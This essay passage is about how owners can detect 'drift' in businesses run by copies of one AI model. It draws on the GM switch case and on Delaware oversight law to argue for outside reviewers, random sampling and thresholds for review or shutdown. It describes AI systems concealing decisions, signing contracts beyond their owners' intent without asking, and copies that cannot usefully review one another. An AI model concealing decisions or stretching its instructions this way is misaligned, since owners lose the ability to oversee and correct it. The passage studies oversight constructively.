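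The GM case is an example of concealment. Valukas found that the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorized a stronger one in 2006 without changing the part number. For years, investigators could not understand why accident figures differed so much between model years when the switch was apparently the same. The engineer later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed the switch, which delayed them further.

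His behavior is much better evidence about him than about the rest of GM, because the investigators he misled were GM employees too. The same reasoning may not hold for an organization run by copies of one AI model. If one copy conceals a decision from the owners, the others would probably do the same in similar circumstances.

Finding no concealment is much less informative than finding it. In the table, 80% of drifted organizations conceal nothing, so finding no concealment lowers the probability of drift only from 5% to about 4%. Even a careful search might also miss concealment, because an organization that hides its decisions well looks the same as one that hides nothing.

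### Why someone outside must count

To learn how often an AI-run organization fails to ask, its owners must know how many situations called for a question. The organization's own records are a poor source for this number, because they include only the questions its systems asked and the unaddressed situations they noticed. If the systems overlooked 90 such situations and asked about the other 10, the records would show no failures to ask.

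Drift makes the problem worse because systems that have come to treat "increase sales" as permission for nearly anything will record the rival's contract as covered by their instructions. They need not falsify anything, since they saw no gap in those instructions. Another copy of the same model would probably interpret the instructions the same way, so it wouldn't be much use as a reviewer.

Outsiders made the important discoveries at GM. They connected the switch to the airbags as early as 2007. GM's staff understood that someone had changed the part only after an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and compared them in 2013. The company had far more information than the expert, but the expert examined the switches instead of relying on the part number.

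An outside reviewer of the wholesaler could work similarly, starting from records that the AI systems don't write. Public notices might show that twelve of the wholesaler's buyers became insolvent last year. The reviewer would then look for the questions the AI systems should have asked about them, and might find only four. Bank statements, signed contracts and customers' complaints could supply other situations to check.

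The reviewer could also take a random sample of decisions. Suppose the systems should have asked before 50 of them and failed to ask in 30 of those cases, or 60%. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 46% and 74%, so a rate of 30% is unlikely. With only 10 such decisions and 6 failures to ask, the range would be roughly 30% to 90%, which is too wide to be of much use. Since most business decisions are routine, the reviewer may have to read several hundred to find 50 that called for a question.

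An outsider will make mistakes too, and may count a situation as unaddressed without knowing that the owners settled it by phone last year. The reviewer should check the list of unaddressed situations with the owners before accusing the systems of anything. Ideally the owners would review it without seeing which questions the systems had asked.

Delaware gives shareholders a legal right to inspect a company's records if they have a proper purpose, such as a credible suspicion of wrongdoing. According to Young Conaway's *Woods v. Sahara Enterprises, Inc* (2020), every Caremark claim that had survived a motion to dismiss in the previous year began with such an inspection. The same note describes how a lack of records can itself justify an inspection. In that case, poor financial results alone weren't enough to suggest wrongdoing, but having no records of overseeing the sister company that managed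 its investments would suggest that the board might not be doing its job.

A missing record is stronger evidence that nobody asked when the organization would normally have kept one. A board may discuss something over lunch and never write it down, but an AI system can log every message it sends. If its log is complete and contains no question, the system almost certainly didn't ask one, although the log can't show whether it should have.

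### Whether owners should presume drift

Under a strict presumption, the owners would treat an organization that skips a required question as having drifted unless it proves otherwise. The main argument for this is that the owners can't easily see why their AI systems didn't ask, while the systems have the relevant records. If the systems had learned the answer from earlier cases, they should be able to point to those cases. The presumption would also encourage developers to build systems that ask, and that record their reasons when they don't.

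Drift may also be especially harmful to miss in an AI-run organization. Because there are few employees to object, a few questions the AI failed to ask may be the only warning the owners get before they discover a year of unwanted contracts.

Some of Delaware's reasons for leniency don't apply to software. Laster mentions the worries that liability will discourage good people from serving and that one person could face liability out of all proportion to their role. AI systems won't turn down a job because they fear a lawsuit. But he also mentions hindsight bias, which is just as much of a problem here. Once the rival's contract has lost money, the owners will think the systems obviously should have asked about it.

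The objection to a strict presumption is that it would usually be wrong. In the example with a 30% skip rate, it would class 315 organizations as drifted, though 285 of them were faithful. Many owners would replace systems that only needed better instructions, and the replacements might be no better at asking. The presumption would also make it easy for owners who never answer messages to blame their systems for not sending any.

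A presumption that failure to ask shows drift would also change behavior, sometimes for the worse. An organization could avoid the presumption by asking about everything, which would tire the owners, and a drifted organization could do this as easily as a faithful one. Letting the organization rebut the presumption from its own records is a weak safeguard, because a capable system could produce a plausible explanation for almost any failure to ask.

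How much evidence of drift the owners need depends on what they would do about it. Suppose undetected drift would cost the wholesaler $100,000, an outside review that would reliably find it costs $7,000, and stopping the AI systems until someone has replaced them costs $50,000. The review is worthwhile if the probability of drift is above 7%, and stopping the systems is worthwhile if it is above 50%. One missed question that raises the probability from 5% to 10% justifies a review but not a shutdown. If faithful organizations skip only 2% of required questions, the same missed question raises the probability to 61%, which would justify a shutdown if the owners had to choose immediately. They would usually do better to pay for the review first, because it costs much less and could save them from replacing a faithful system.

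So a presumption of drift is too harsh as a verdict, but it is reasonable if it only starts an inquiry and someone outside the organization judges the explanation. The wholesaler's owners should find out who knew that the customer was a rival, whether anyone tried to ask, and what else the systems have signed since. They should also tell the systems now whether they may supply rivals, because that instruction will be useful regardless of what the inquiry finds.
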